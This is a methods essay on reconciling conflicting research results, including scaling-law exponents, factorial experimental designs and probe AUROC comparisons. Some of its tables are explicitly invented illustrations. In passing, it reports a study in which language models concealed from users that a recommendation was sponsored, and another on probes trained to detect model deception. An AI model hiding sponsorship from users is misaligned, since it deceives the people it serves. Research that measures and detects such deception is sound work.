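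The last step in the table, from 0.571 to 0.497, both tuned the optimiser and removed the learning-rate decay, because the tuned models had a constant learning rate after the warm-up. The right baseline for tuning is therefore 0.602. With that baseline, the three corrections that lead to the final result, which don't include decay, add up to the full drop of 0.338. Nobody fitted an exponent with both matched decay and the tuned settings, so we don't know how the two would combine.

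The sizes of the steps also depend on the dataset. On OpenWebText2, which is closer to the first study's data, counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.165, shortening the warm-up by 0.096 and tuning by 0.085. Counting the last layer caused almost half the drop there, compared with 38% on RefinedWeb.

Because both sides of the disagreement were reproduced in one codebase, with the same family of models and the same data, differences in data or architecture between the original studies aren't needed to explain most of the gap. They might explain some of the rest, since the reproduction on RefinedWeb gave 0.835 and the original was 0.88. On OpenWebText2 the reproduction gave 0.864, with an interval that includes 0.88.

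The tuning could have favoured the expected answer, because Porian and colleagues chose the optimiser settings by training every model on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the second study recommends. They estimated that ideal tuning for every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032, which is small compared with the total drop but about as large as the effect of decay.

### The explanation that came with the second study

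Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. The first study spread this decay over about 131 billion tokens, regardless of how long the best run for a given budget was. If a run stopped much earlier, its learning rate had hardly fallen, so its loss was worse than it could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less effective and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They also mentioned that the first study used much smaller models.

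They showed that a badly matched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. If it harms every model size about equally, the best size stays the same. It changes the exponent only if it shifts the best size by a different proportion at small budgets than at large ones.

Porian and colleagues tested the effect of learning-rate decay. In their reproduction, the best runs were so short that the learning rate had decayed by less than 1.5%. Matching the decay to each compute budget lowered the loss substantially, as Hoffmann and colleagues would have expected, but lowered the exponent by only 0.031. The tuned models then reached an exponent of 0.497 without any decay.

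Porian and colleagues say they disproved the hypothesis, but it would be more accurate to say that decay had a small effect and wasn't necessary. They also acknowledge that the second study's phrase "learning rate schedule" could include the warm-up, which had a much larger effect. They took the phrase to mean decay because the supporting experiment varied only the decay.

Some papers still give a single cause for the disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the first study's result to extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged. But Porian and colleagues also took losses from partway through their constant-rate runs and still got an exponent of about 0.5.

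### What a different order would show

As in the earlier four-cell example, the size assigned to each correction can depend on which corrections have already been made. The three corrections leading to 0.497 can each be applied or left out, which gives eight combinations, and Porian and colleagues report five of them.

| Warm-up | Optimiser | Last layer left out | Last layer counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
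| Long | Original | 0.835 | 0.706 |
| Short | Original | – | 0.602 |
| Long | Tuned | 0.717 | – |
| Short | Tuned | – | 0.497 |

The 0.717 comes from an extra experiment that kept the tuned optimiser but restored the long warm-up and the old count. It was meant to reproduce the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and it came close. It also gives the effect of tuning first, which lowers the exponent by 0.118 from the original settings. Tuning after the other two corrections lowers it by 0.105, so the order makes little difference to tuning's share.

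We can't make the same comparison for the other two corrections, counting the last layer and shortening the warm-up. With the tuned optimiser, they together lower the exponent by 0.220, but the reported results don't show how much of that drop comes from each.

Filling in the table shouldn't require more training. Counting the last layer changes only the analysis, and Porian and colleagues have already trained models with all four combinations of warm-up and optimiser. They released their data and code, so someone could recount the parameters and the compute, then fit the three missing exponents.

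### An explanation based on counting

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from the second study's result and tried to recover the first, mostly without training models. They used the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their losses:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other terms are the added loss from a limited model and limited text. The formula implies an exponent of β/(α + β), which is 0.46 with the original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed the data and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, and their constants give 0.51.

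Pearce and Song then rewrote the formula to leave out the embedding parameters. In a typical model, the number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the width, while the number of other parameters grows roughly with its cube. Embeddings therefore make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but less than 5% of one with a billion. When Pearce and Song simulated models in the first study's size range and fitted a power law, they got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

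They attribute much of the discrepancy to an interaction between how parameters are counted and small scale. Leaving out the embeddings makes almost no difference for very large models, and small scale doesn't raise the exponent by itself. When they trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, they got an exponent of 0.49 by counting all parameters and 0.74 by leaving out the embeddings. Matching the decay to several training lengths gave 0.49, the same as using no decay, which agrees with the finding that decay matters little.

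The simulation depends on the formula being right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small for its amount of data, because it assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. The experiment with tiny models doesn't rely on the formula, but it used about a thousandth of the compute of Porian and colleagues' experiments.

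### Do the two explanations conflict?

The teams' explanations differ partly because they address different gaps. Porian and colleagues start from the first study's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song try to explain its batch-size-adjusted exponent of 0.73. That adjustment had already removed most of the effect that Porian and colleagues attribute to tuning, so Pearce and Song had less to explain.

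Porian and colleagues give another reason, saying that Pearce and Song reached about 0.73 instead of 0.88 because they overlooked the warm-up. But Porian and colleagues' own tuned models gave 0.717 even with the long warm-up, which suggests that the optimiser settings matter more here.

The teams also differ on the size of the effect of counting, which is 0.129 in Porian and colleagues' stepwise experiment and about 0.25 to 0.28 in Pearce and Song's work. Both could be right, because Porian and colleagues measured it with a long warm-up and an untuned optimiser, and Pearce and Song had neither problem.

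Running one of the missing cells, with the short warm-up and tuned optimiser but the last layer left out of the count, would help settle this. If the corrections don't interact, its exponent should be 0.497 + 0.129, or about 0.63. Pearce and Song's results suggest a value closer to 0.74. A result near 0.74 would mean that the warm-up hardly matters once the optimiser is tuned, at least under the old count, and that the two teams had divided up much the same gap by making the corrections in different orders. A result near 0.63 would mean that counting explains only a little over half of the gap between 0.717 and 0.497, and that Pearce and Song's account leaves out an important cause.

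### Changing Chinchilla's parameter counts on purpose

The second study's parameter counts were also ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula to calculate the size of each of the second study's 50 models from the published dimensions. Their results differed from the published count for every model, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the loss formula with both sets of counts, and with a third set from a modified formula. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter in all three cases.

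They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but not how it varied with compute. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed that trend, because it affects small models proportionally more. The largest subtraction, about 40 million, removes around 95% of the smallest model's count and almost none of the largest's, much like leaving the last layer out of the count.

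Across these additions and subtractions, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near its refitted value of 0.37, the exponent for model size would range from about 0.65 with the largest subtraction to 0.43 with the largest addition. The second study's result is therefore robust to the actual ambiguity in its counts, but a distortion like the one in the first study would have moved its exponent much of the way towards 0.73. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted existing results instead of training new models, so they couldn't test how a different warm-up or batch size would have affected the second study.

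## How can a comparison be designed to separate each factor?

If someone can still run both methods, a few more runs can show how much bf16 worsens the results, which can't be determined from the results of studies A and B alone. The number of runs needed depends mainly on whether the factors interact.

### Before changing any factor

The first step is to reproduce the original cell on the new set-up. If study A's settings don't give about 0.80 there, some unlisted factor also differs, and its effect will be included in every later comparison. Before starting their main experiment, Aamir and Bin Adil required their new software to match their earlier results on the original questions. The model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42.2% of episodes, within the earlier confidence interval of 36.2% to 47.3%. A change of several points could also fall within an interval that wide,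 so a team looking for smaller effects needs a stricter check, such as comparing the two runs item by item.

The next step is to measure the noise floor by repeating that cell. Youden (1952), in *Control and Measurement of Experimental Error*, warned that repeats made in quick succession agree too well, because conditions have had no time to change. Chemists ran duplicate analyses side by side, then used the close agreement to judge results obtained at different times. Similar problems occur in software. Aamir and Bin Adil found that some thresholds moved by up to 0.02 even with a fixed random seed, because Python went through the questions in a different order each time the program started. Repeats within one process wouldn't have revealed this. It is therefore better to restart the program between repeats, and to vary whatever differed by chance between the two studies, such as the training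 seed.

Youden also recommended changing the order of measurements so that slow drifts cancel out. If a team runs all its fp32 cells on Monday and all its bf16 cells on Tuesday, any change to the server overnight will look like an effect of precision. Mixing the order avoids this without requiring extra runs.

The list of changed factors should include settings that nobody chose. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives several examples in *Numerical accuracy* (2026). On recent Nvidia GPUs, a nominally fp32 calculation can use TF32, a format with only 10 mantissa bits, the same number as fp16. By default, PyTorch allows this for convolution but not for matrix multiplication. A separate setting, on by default, lets some GPUs round the running totals in bf16 calculations. So "fp32" and "bf16" can mean different arithmetic on two computers, and an upgrade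 can change the defaults. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which compares separate implementations, deals with this by giving them all one configuration file that overrides any conflicting default.

Every cell should use the same inputs. *TCARD* (2026), which screened 15 optional components of a prompt, scored every combination on the same 200 maths problems so that differences would reflect only the prompt. Using the same inputs also reduces noise. If each AUROC has variance σ² and the errors in two cells have correlation *r*, then:

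variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − *r*)

If each cell has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between two cells has a standard error of 0.028 when the teams use separate test sets. If a shared test set gives the two estimates a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.009. When the template is one of the factors, the text has to change between cells, but the statements inside the template can stay the same.

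Finally, the team should fix its analysis plan before it sees the results. The plan includes the metric, the rule for choosing a layer, the size of effect that counts as real, and what happens if a cell fails. Aamir and Bin Adil committed their hypotheses, pass marks and order of work to a public repository before collecting data, and listed every later departure. The plan should also account for multiple comparisons, because seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real effects.

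A fixed plan needn't take up all the measurement time. In the 1961 article on physical constants, Youden suggested using about three quarters of it for the plan and leaving the rest for "shots in the dark".

### One change at a time

The most familiar plan is to start from the original cell and change one factor at a time, restoring each before changing the next. With *k* factors, this takes *k* + 1 cells. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, compared number formats, GPU types and batch sizes this way while holding software versions and random seeds fixed.

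Each comparison gives the effect of changing one factor from the original settings, even if the factors interact. Someone who plans to keep study A's method and change only the precision needs to know this effect. But these comparisons don't show whether the effect would be the same if another factor had also been changed.

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five published improvements to small language models, including an extra "gate" on the attention output. Adding only the gate to the basic model lowered the loss by 0.019. Averaged over combinations with the other improvements, adding the gate raised the loss by 0.002, which was within the noise. A researcher who tested each improvement only by itself would have recommended the gate, even though it adds almost nothing, on average, alongside the others.

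A second plan starts with one study's method and changes one factor at a time to match the other's, keeping each change in place, as in the scaling-law decomposition. If the studies differ in *k* factors, this plan needs *k* − 1 bridging runs. The differences between successive runs always add up to the combined difference, so the plan suits a team that wants to explain a particular disagreement. However, the size of each step can depend on the order of the changes, as in the earlier four-cell example.

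### Three factors in four cells

Youden showed how to get more information from the same number of runs by changing two factors at once. If the original settings are *x*, *y* and *z*, and the new ones are *x*′, *y*′ and *z*′, a one-at-a-time plan uses *xyz*, *x*′*yz*, *xy*′*z* and *xyz*′. Youden's plan uses *xyz*, *xy*′*z*′, *x*′*yz*′ and *x*′*y*′*z*. Here is Youden's plan for study A, with invented results for the three new cells.

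| Cell | Estimator | Layer | Precision | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *xyz* | logistic regression | 16 | fp32 | 0.80 |
| *xy*′*z*′ | logistic regression | 20 | bf16 | 0.84 |
| *x*′*yz*′ | difference of means | 16 | bf16 | 0.69 |
| *x*′*y*′*z* | difference of means | 20 | fp32 | 0.75 |

To estimate the effect of a factor, average the two cells with its new setting and subtract the average of the two with its old setting:

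Estimator: (0.69 + 0.75)/2 − (0.80 + 0.84)/2 = −0.10

Layer: (0.84 + 0.75)/2 − (0.80 + 0.69)/2 = +0.05

Precision: (0.84 + 0.69)/2 − (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = −0.01

This works because each setting of a factor appears once with each setting of every other factor. Logistic regression and difference of means each have one cell at layer 16 and one at layer 20, so a constant effect of layer cancels out of the comparison between them.

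Every estimate uses all four results, which makes it less noisy. If the cells have independent errors with variance σ², the difference between two single cells has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The difference between two averages of two cells each has variance σ²/2 + σ²/2 = σ², which is half as large for the same number of runs.

The price is that interactions get into the estimates. In the cells with logistic regression, the layer and the precision are both old or both new. In the cells with difference of means, exactly one of them is new. Comparing the estimators therefore also compares "both or neither" with "exactly one", which is where an interaction between layer and precision shows up:

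estimate for estimator = average effect of estimator − ½ × (interaction of layer and precision)

The effects of the other two factors are also aliased with interactions. The layer estimate includes the interaction of estimator and precision, and the precision estimate includes the interaction of estimator and layer.

So the estimate of −0.01 for precision might not reflect any effect of precision. The four results would be the same if bf16 had no effect, difference of means lowered the AUROC by 0.11, layer 20 raised it by 0.04, and the combination of the two added another 0.02.

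Study B changed all three factors, so it provides a fifth cell. If the factors don't interact, the plan predicts an AUROC of 0.80 − 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.74 for study B, while the alternative explanation predicts 0.75. The actual result was 0.74, which favours the explanation without interactions if the noise floor is well below 0.01, although several interactions that cancel out would also give 0.74. Three more cells would complete the full factorial design, which runs all 2³ = 8 combinations and estimates every interaction separately.

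Repeating the four cells wouldn't help, because the same effects would be mixed together each time. Sengupta's larger plan had the same limit. It used 16 of the 32 combinations of five improvements and ran each with two random seeds. Each single-factor effect was aliased only with the interaction of the other four factors, and each two-factor interaction only with the interaction of the other three. This is much safer than the four-cell plan, because interactions among three or four factors are usually small, but running a second seed did not separate the aliased effects.

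The second seed gave a better measure of noise. Sengupta had first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, using a method that assumes most of them are zero. Many of the effects were real, so the method counted them as noise and gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 per run. Repeated runs gave 0.0036. With this lower estimate, four of the five improvements and six of the ten pairwise interactions were distinguishable from noise. The largest interaction was between a new optimiser and a change to the attention layers. If the three-factor interactions are negligible, the optimiser lowered the loss by 0.063 without the attention change and by 0.038 with it.

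### Seven factors in eight cells

The advantage grows with the number of factors. Youden, who credits the plan to the statistician Frank Yates, showed how to test seven factors in eight cells. The first cell has all the original settings, and each of the others changes four of the seven. Each factor has its original setting in four cells and its new setting in the other four.

The difference between two averages of four has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, compared with 2σ² for changing one factor at a time. A team can so reach the same accuracy with a quarter of the measurements, or detect effects half as large with the same number. Youden illustrated this with the gravity experiment that used each of two rules for 32 measurements. The experimenters could have tested the rule and six other factors with the same 64 measurements by making eight at each of eight combinations of settings.

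In this table, each cell has one measurement with variance σ².

| Plan | Cells for 3 factors | Variance of an effect | Cells for 7 factors | Variance of an effect | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 4 | 2σ² | 8 | 2σ² | invisible |
| Stepwise path | 4 | 2σ² | 8 | 2σ² | included in the steps |
| Youden's fraction | 4 | σ² | 8 | σ²/2 | mixed with single-factor effects |
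| Full factorial | 8 | σ²/2 | 128 | σ²/32 | measured separately |

The eight-cell plan uses its eight results to estimate seven effects and an average, which leaves none to estimate anything else. Each effect is aliased with three two-factor interactions, among others. Plackett and Burman published similar plans for larger numbers of factors in 1946. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) notes that experimenters typically use these plans to pick out the important factors from a large pool before running further experiments.

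Youden accepted the aliasing because the changes in a physics experiment are usually too small to interact much. The plan works only to the extent that these interactions are small.

### When the changes aren't small

Some changes that look small in studies of model internals have large effects. When Huang moved an ablation from one side of the output projection to the other, the two sets of scores for the same nominal heads had a correlation of only 0.057. After a change like that, the experiment is measuring something else, so there is no reason to expect the prompts or the layer to have the same effect as before.

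A new prompt template can also be a large change. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used the same data with different templates to compute directions for steering a model's behaviour. The cosine similarities between the directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, even though their average effects on behaviour were similar. Treating the template as a minor factor might be reasonable if a study measures the average effect on behaviour, but not if it measures the direction itself.

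Even changes that are small on their own can interact. In Khatri's experiments, the effect of batch size depended almost entirely on the number format. Changing the batch size altered none of the recorded tokens in fp32, but in bf16 the two runs were producing different tokens for 25% of examples by the 20th token.

The extreme case is overflow, where values are too large for the number format. Gemma-3-4B works in bf16 and fp32, but its activations overflow in fp16. If an eight-cell plan for Gemma used fp16 as the new precision, four cells would return no usable activations, and the other four couldn't separate the remaining six factors. According to PyTorch's documentation, values near a format's limit can also overflow on one type of hardware but not another, which would be an interaction between precision and GPU. A short trial run in each number format on each GPU would often catch overflow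 before the main experiment.

A full factorial is worth running when there are only a few factors and at least two of them are large changes, or when readers will want the result for a specific combination. Probing studies can often run one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes to detect deception, using different combinations of instructions, training facts, token positions and layers. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while none of the other three factors accounted for more than 2.7%.

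These shares depend on which settings the experimenters included. Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers, and a wider range might have given the layer a larger share. A team that moved from layer 20 to layer 25 would still have to compare those two layers, because a share of variance doesn't measure the effect of any particular change.

### Two groups and one text simplifier

In *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions*, Popović, Arvan and colleagues (2023) crossed the random seed, software versions and computing environment while keeping the training and test data the same. They worked in two groups on a published system that rewrites Wikipedia sentences in simpler English.

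Popović and colleagues divide the possible differences into three kinds. Methodological factors, such as the type of network, are choices that researchers make to improve the result. Arbitrary factors, such as the random seed, have no value for later uses of the method. Incidental factors, such as the version of a library, are outside the researchers' direct control. They recommend recording the methodological factors, controlling the incidental ones and averaging over the arbitrary ones.

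The second group redid more of the original work at each step. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a simplification written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the second group redid | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the original score) | 84.51 |
| Scoring | 84.51 |
| Generating the text and scoring | 86.53 |
| Training, generating and scoring | 88.81 |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show a gap of 4.3 points. About half of it appeared when the group generated new text from the original trained model. The other half appeared when the group retrained the model, and could easily be due to the random seed, since scores ranged from 84.47 to 89.59 when the group trained the same model with 36 seeds.

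The first group scored the original text at 85.60, more than a point higher than the second group did, even though the scoring step appears to have little effect in this table. On the newly generated text, the two groups' scores differed by only 0.08. This comparison is imperfect because each group generated its own copy of the new text. But both copies had identical scores on a second metric, which suggests that the copies were the same and that the effect of the scoring environment depended on which text was scored.

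The first group also trained a newer type of network, with two versions of a translation program and two ways of preparing the text. It then processed each output in four ways: with or without removing symbols for unknown words, and with or without "detokenising", which restores normal spacing and punctuation. This makes a full factorial with four factors and 16 cells. The second metric, SARI, compares the output with both the original sentence and a person's simplification. Averaging the published SARI scores over the other two factors gives:

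| | Older version | Newer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not detokenised | 32.61 | 28.95 |
| Detokenised | 32.78 | 32.81 |

Popović and colleagues compared the overall averages and found that the newer version did worse on SARI. The table shows that the whole deficit comes from output that was not detokenised. With normal spacing restored, the versions tied. BLEU has a similar interaction, with the newer version leading by 7.4 points when the unknown-word symbols stayed in and by 3.7 points when they were removed.

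The group reports only one trained network for each combination of program version and text preparation, so the difference between versions includes random variation between training runs. The two versions also use different machine-learning frameworks. Only the second group varied the seed, and it didn't train the newer network, so we don't know how much the newer network's scores would vary with the seed.

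### Eight cells for a direction

Suppose a second team gets a lower AUROC for a published direction, and its study differs from the original in seven ways. The original direction was the difference between two class means at a fixed layer. The second team used the weights of a logistic regression at the layer that did best in cross-validation. It also changed the prompt template, the activation extraction library, the precision, the batch size and the GPU. This is an eight-cell Youden-type plan for the seven factors. The model is small enough to run in fp32 on either GPU.

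| Cell | Estimator | Layer rule | Template | Library | Precision | Batch size | GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | means | fixed | old | Transformers | fp32 | 4 | A100 |
| 2 | means | fixed | old | TransformerLens | bf16 | 16 | L4 |
| 3 | means | search | new | TransformerLens | fp32 | 16 | A100 |
| 4 | means | search | new | Transformers | bf16 | 4 | L4 |
| 5 | logistic | fixed | new | TransformerLens | fp32 | 4 | L4 |
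| 6 | logistic | fixed | new | Transformers | bf16 | 16 | A100 |
| 7 | logistic | search | old | Transformers | fp32 | 16 | L4 |
| 8 | logistic | search | old | TransformerLens | bf16 | 4 | A100 |

The effect of precision is the average AUROC of cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 minus the average of cells 1, 3, 5 and 7. The effect of the GPU is the average of cells 2, 4, 5 and 7 minus the average of the rest. Each GPU is used in two of the four bf16 cells and two of the four fp32 cells, so a constant GPU effect cancels out of the precision estimate.

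The order of the columns matters. The estimator, layer rule and template are probably the largest changes, and the interactions between them are probably the largest interactions. This order aliases the interaction between any two of them with the effect of the third, where it will do the least harm. The estimate for precision is aliased with three smaller interactions: estimator with GPU, layer rule with batch size, and template with library. If the team had swapped the template and precision columns, the interaction between estimator and layer rule would have been included in the estimate for precision and might have hidden precision's own effect.

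AUROC is a better outcome for this plan than cosine similarity to the original direction, because the layer changes between cells and directions from different layers aren't directly comparable. Changes in cosine similarity also aren't additive, even when the factors don't interact. The team should record which layer the search picks in each cell, because when two layers are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference could change the choice and look like a large effect of precision.

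If the team saves the activations from every layer in the eight runs, it can try another estimator or layer rule without running the model again. Each run can supply all four combinations of estimator and layer rule, giving 32 cells instead of eight. This removes most of the aliasing between single-factor effects and two-factor interactions. The estimate for precision is then aliased with only one two-factor interaction, between template and library. The extra cells don't reduce the noise in that estimate as much as separate runs would, because the four cells from each run share any errors in its activations.

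If the remaining aliasing matters, the team can also run the mirror image of the plan, with every setting reversed. Two-factor interactions shift the single-factor estimates in opposite directions in the two plans, so averaging the two sets of estimates cancels them. The mirror image of cell 1 is the second team's original study, in which all seven settings are changed. A full factorial would fill all 128 cells and need 32 runs of the model, one for each combination of template, library, precision, batch size and GPU.

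An alternative that needs fewer runs is to work in stages. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) did this with five settings for training small language models. The first stage ran 16 of the 32 combinations. A later stage held the most harmful factor, batch size, constant and tested for interactions among the other four. For the direction, the team could start with the eight-cell plan, then test every combination of the two or three factors that turned out to matter.

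Comparing one stage of a study with another can introduce new confounds. In Chavarro Polania's first runs, which lasted two minutes and used one seed, the length of the final learning-rate decline had an effect of 0.045. In five-minute runs with five seeds, the effect was 0.005 and indistinguishable from zero. Chavarro Polania concludes that the early result did not replicate, but the reruns changed both the training time and the number of seeds. The effect of batch size also fell, from 0.185 to 0.082, so the early effect of decline length may have been real for two-minute runs.

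### Separating precision from the GPU

The eight-cell plan needs a model that can run in every combination of precision and GPU. Khatri's two larger models couldn't. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 GB for its weights in fp32, at four bytes each, and an L4 has 24 GB of memory. These are the combinations that Khatri ran:

| | fp32 | bf16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L4 | Gemma | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
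| A100 | Llama, Qwen | – |

Gemma has about 4 billion parameters, so its fp32 weights take about 16 GB and fit on the L4. Precision can therefore be changed without changing the GPU. But no Gemma run used the A100, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the GPU. Two more Gemma runs on the A100, one in fp32 and one in bf16, would complete the full factorial design and show whether precision and GPU interact.

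For Llama and Qwen, one bridging run each in bf16 on the A100 would give the effect of precision on that GPU and the effect of the GPU in bf16. The team couldn't test whether the two factors interact, because the fourth combination of GPU and precision doesn't fit in memory. They could use Gemma to see whether an interaction is likely, but would have to assume that the larger models behave the same way.

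A comparison of GPUs also has to keep the software fixed. When Chavarro Polania repeated some runs on a second computer, the best recipe still ranked first but the order of the others changed. The second computer had a different operating system as well as a different GPU, so we can't tell whether either caused the change. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) kept the software environment the same when it ran one model on two Nvidia GPUs of the same architecture. It also used identical requests and a batch-invariant server. The generated tokens still differed in about 58% of calls on the main test questions. Batch invariance had removed the effect of batch size, but it doesn't make two GPUs round in the same way. However, no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

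## What can be concluded when the original study cannot be rerun?

Often nobody outside the original team can run both methods. With a closed model, only the company that owns it can read the activations. In other cases the code is missing, or the original runs are too expensive for the second team to repeat. If we have only study A's published AUROC of 0.80, we can still draw some conclusions about the gap of −0.06, but they depend on extra assumptions or on data from elsewhere.

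### Limits on one effect

If we ignore noise and interactions, the effects of estimator, layer and precision add up to −0.06. Suppose we have good reason to think that precision changes the AUROC by at most 0.01 in either direction, and the layer by at most 0.03. The estimator's effect is then most negative if the other two changes both raised the AUROC, and least negative if they both lowered it:

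Lowest: −0.06 − 0.03 − 0.01 = −0.10

Highest: −0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = −0.02

So the new estimator lowered the AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.10. We know the direction of its effect without any new runs, but not much about its size.

Allowing for interactions widens the range. Three factors have four interactions, so if each is at most 0.005 in size, together they can extend the range by up to 0.02 at each end.

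| Assumption | Range for the estimator's effect |
| --- | --- |
| No interactions | −0.10 to −0.02 |
| No interactions, and layer 20 doesn't lower the AUROC | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Interactions of up to 0.02 in total | −0.12 to 0 |
| Interactions of up to 0.05 in total | −0.15 to +0.03 |

An interaction of 0.05, as in the earlier four-cell example, is enough to leave even the sign of the effect unknown. Noise widens the range in every row. If the gap has a standard error of 0.009, a 95% margin adds about 0.02 at each end.

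These bounds are much less useful for small effects, because the range for one factor is twice as wide as the sum of the limits on the others. If we know only that the estimator changed the AUROC by at most 0.10 and the layer by at most 0.03, precision could have changed it by anything from −0.19 to +0.07. A reader who wants to know about bf16 learns more from direct measurements such as Khatri's. Such measurements could also justify the limit of 0.01, if they carry over to this model and task.

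### Moving one study towards the other

If the second team can still run its own study, it can change its settings one at a time to match the original ones. This is one-sided bridging, because every bridging run uses the second team's set-up. Here are some invented results for study B.

| Run | Estimator | Layer | Precision | AUROC | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study B | difference of means | 20 | bf16 | 0.74 | – |
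| Bridging run 1 | difference of means | 20 | fp32 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Bridging run 2 | difference of means | 16 | fp32 | 0.76 | +0.01 |
| Bridging run 3 | logistic regression | 16 | fp32 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| Study A, as published | logistic regression | 16 | fp32 | 0.80 | +0.02 |

Each bridging run estimates the effect of one change on the second team's set-up, given the changes already made. In the third run all the listed settings match study A's, but the AUROC is still 0.02 lower. This remaining gap combines the effects of everything study A didn't report, such as the regularisation constant or a library version, with noise and any mistakes in either team's work. Any one of these effects could be larger than 0.02, because some of them may cancel out.

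Adjusting the unreported settings until the gap closes doesn't show which settings study A used. If the team tries 20 regularisation constants and one of them gives 0.80, that constant is only a possible explanation for the gap.

A single unreported choice can produce a large gap between two studies' results. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce, from a paper's text alone, an experiment on whether language models hide the fact that a recommendation is sponsored. The original concealment rate was about 96%, but the reproduction got 3%. In the reproduction, the language model that graded the replies also read the tested models' reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The grader counted this as disclosure, although the user had not been told about the sponsorship.

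Matching the reported settings can even make a replication less like the original experiment. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a benchmark that was supposed to compare two system prompts, A and B, for Claude. Because of a coding error, all 60 calls, whether labelled A or B, used the same third prompt, so they measured how much Claude's answers vary with a fixed prompt. Anyone who copied prompts A and B from the description would have run a different experiment. According to the audit, recalculation can correct arithmetic but can't recover conditions that nobody recorded.

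*Planning or Improvisation* used one-sided bridging towards a closed model. Jacopin moved the end of the prompt to the newline, to match Anthropic's study of rhyme planning. The rhyme still didn't follow the injected word, even with an open transcoder of 2.5 million features, the closest available match to Anthropic's 30 million. The runs could have detected redirection rates as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder, far below the rate Anthropic reported.

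So where the prompt ends doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, at least in these small models. It might still matter in Claude, where Jacopin couldn't vary it. The remaining gap combines the effects of all the other differences between the two studies.

### Splitting a gap using data on individuals

Some studies differ mainly in the people or examples they sampled. If both teams publish their results for each participant, a statistical method can estimate how much those differences matter without new experiments. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, divide the gap between two experiments into four parts:

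gap = sampling variability + covariate shift + mediation shift + residual

Sampling variability includes chance and the exaggeration caused by publishing only significant findings. Covariate shift is the part due to differences in measured background characteristics, such as age. Mediation shift is the part due to the treatment having a different effect on a measured intermediate step, such as mood. The residual is the part that these three components do not explain.

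Researchers can estimate covariate shift by reweighting the replication's participants to resemble the original sample and measuring how much the gap between the two studies' results shrinks. The same arithmetic works for a probe's accuracy. In this invented example, two teams test a probe on different mixes of short and long statements.

| | Share of short statements | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | Overall accuracy |
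| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First team | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Second team | 40% | 85% | 70% | 76% |
| Second team, reweighted | 80% | 85% | 70% | 82% |

Reweighting reduces the gap from 10 points to 4. The mix of lengths therefore accounts for 6 points, and the other 4 are residual.

The method requires that both experiments use the same design and the same statistical estimator, and that every kind of participant in the original also appear in the replication. If the second team had tested no short statements, no weighting could correct for the gap. The method also can't separate the factors in studies A and B. Both studies used the same test statements, so there is no covariate shift to find, and the whole −0.06, apart from noise, would end up in the residual.

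Jin and colleagues applied their method to three pairs of studies in behavioural science and found little evidence that measured differences between the samples explained the gaps.

One pair of studies tested whether moving the eyes from side to side while recalling a video of a car crash makes people more open to misinformation. In the original study, the eye movements lowered scores on a 15-question test by about 1.14 questions, compared with 0.09 in the replication. The replicators suggested that their participants' higher depression scores might be responsible. But matching the samples on depression, age, sex and other measures barely changed the gap between the results, which remained large. Culture isn't an obvious explanation either, because another replication in the Netherlands, where the original study was run, also found almost no effect.

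In the second pair, a comedy clip raised the value that students put on delayed payments by about $3 in the original study and lowered it by 6 cents in the replication. The replicators thought that the clip had failed to improve their students' mood, perhaps because the comedian had since died, but matching the samples on mood didn't reduce the gap. If the original study would have been published whatever its result, some unmeasured factor probably caused the gap, but if publication required a significant result, chance and selective publication could explain all of it.

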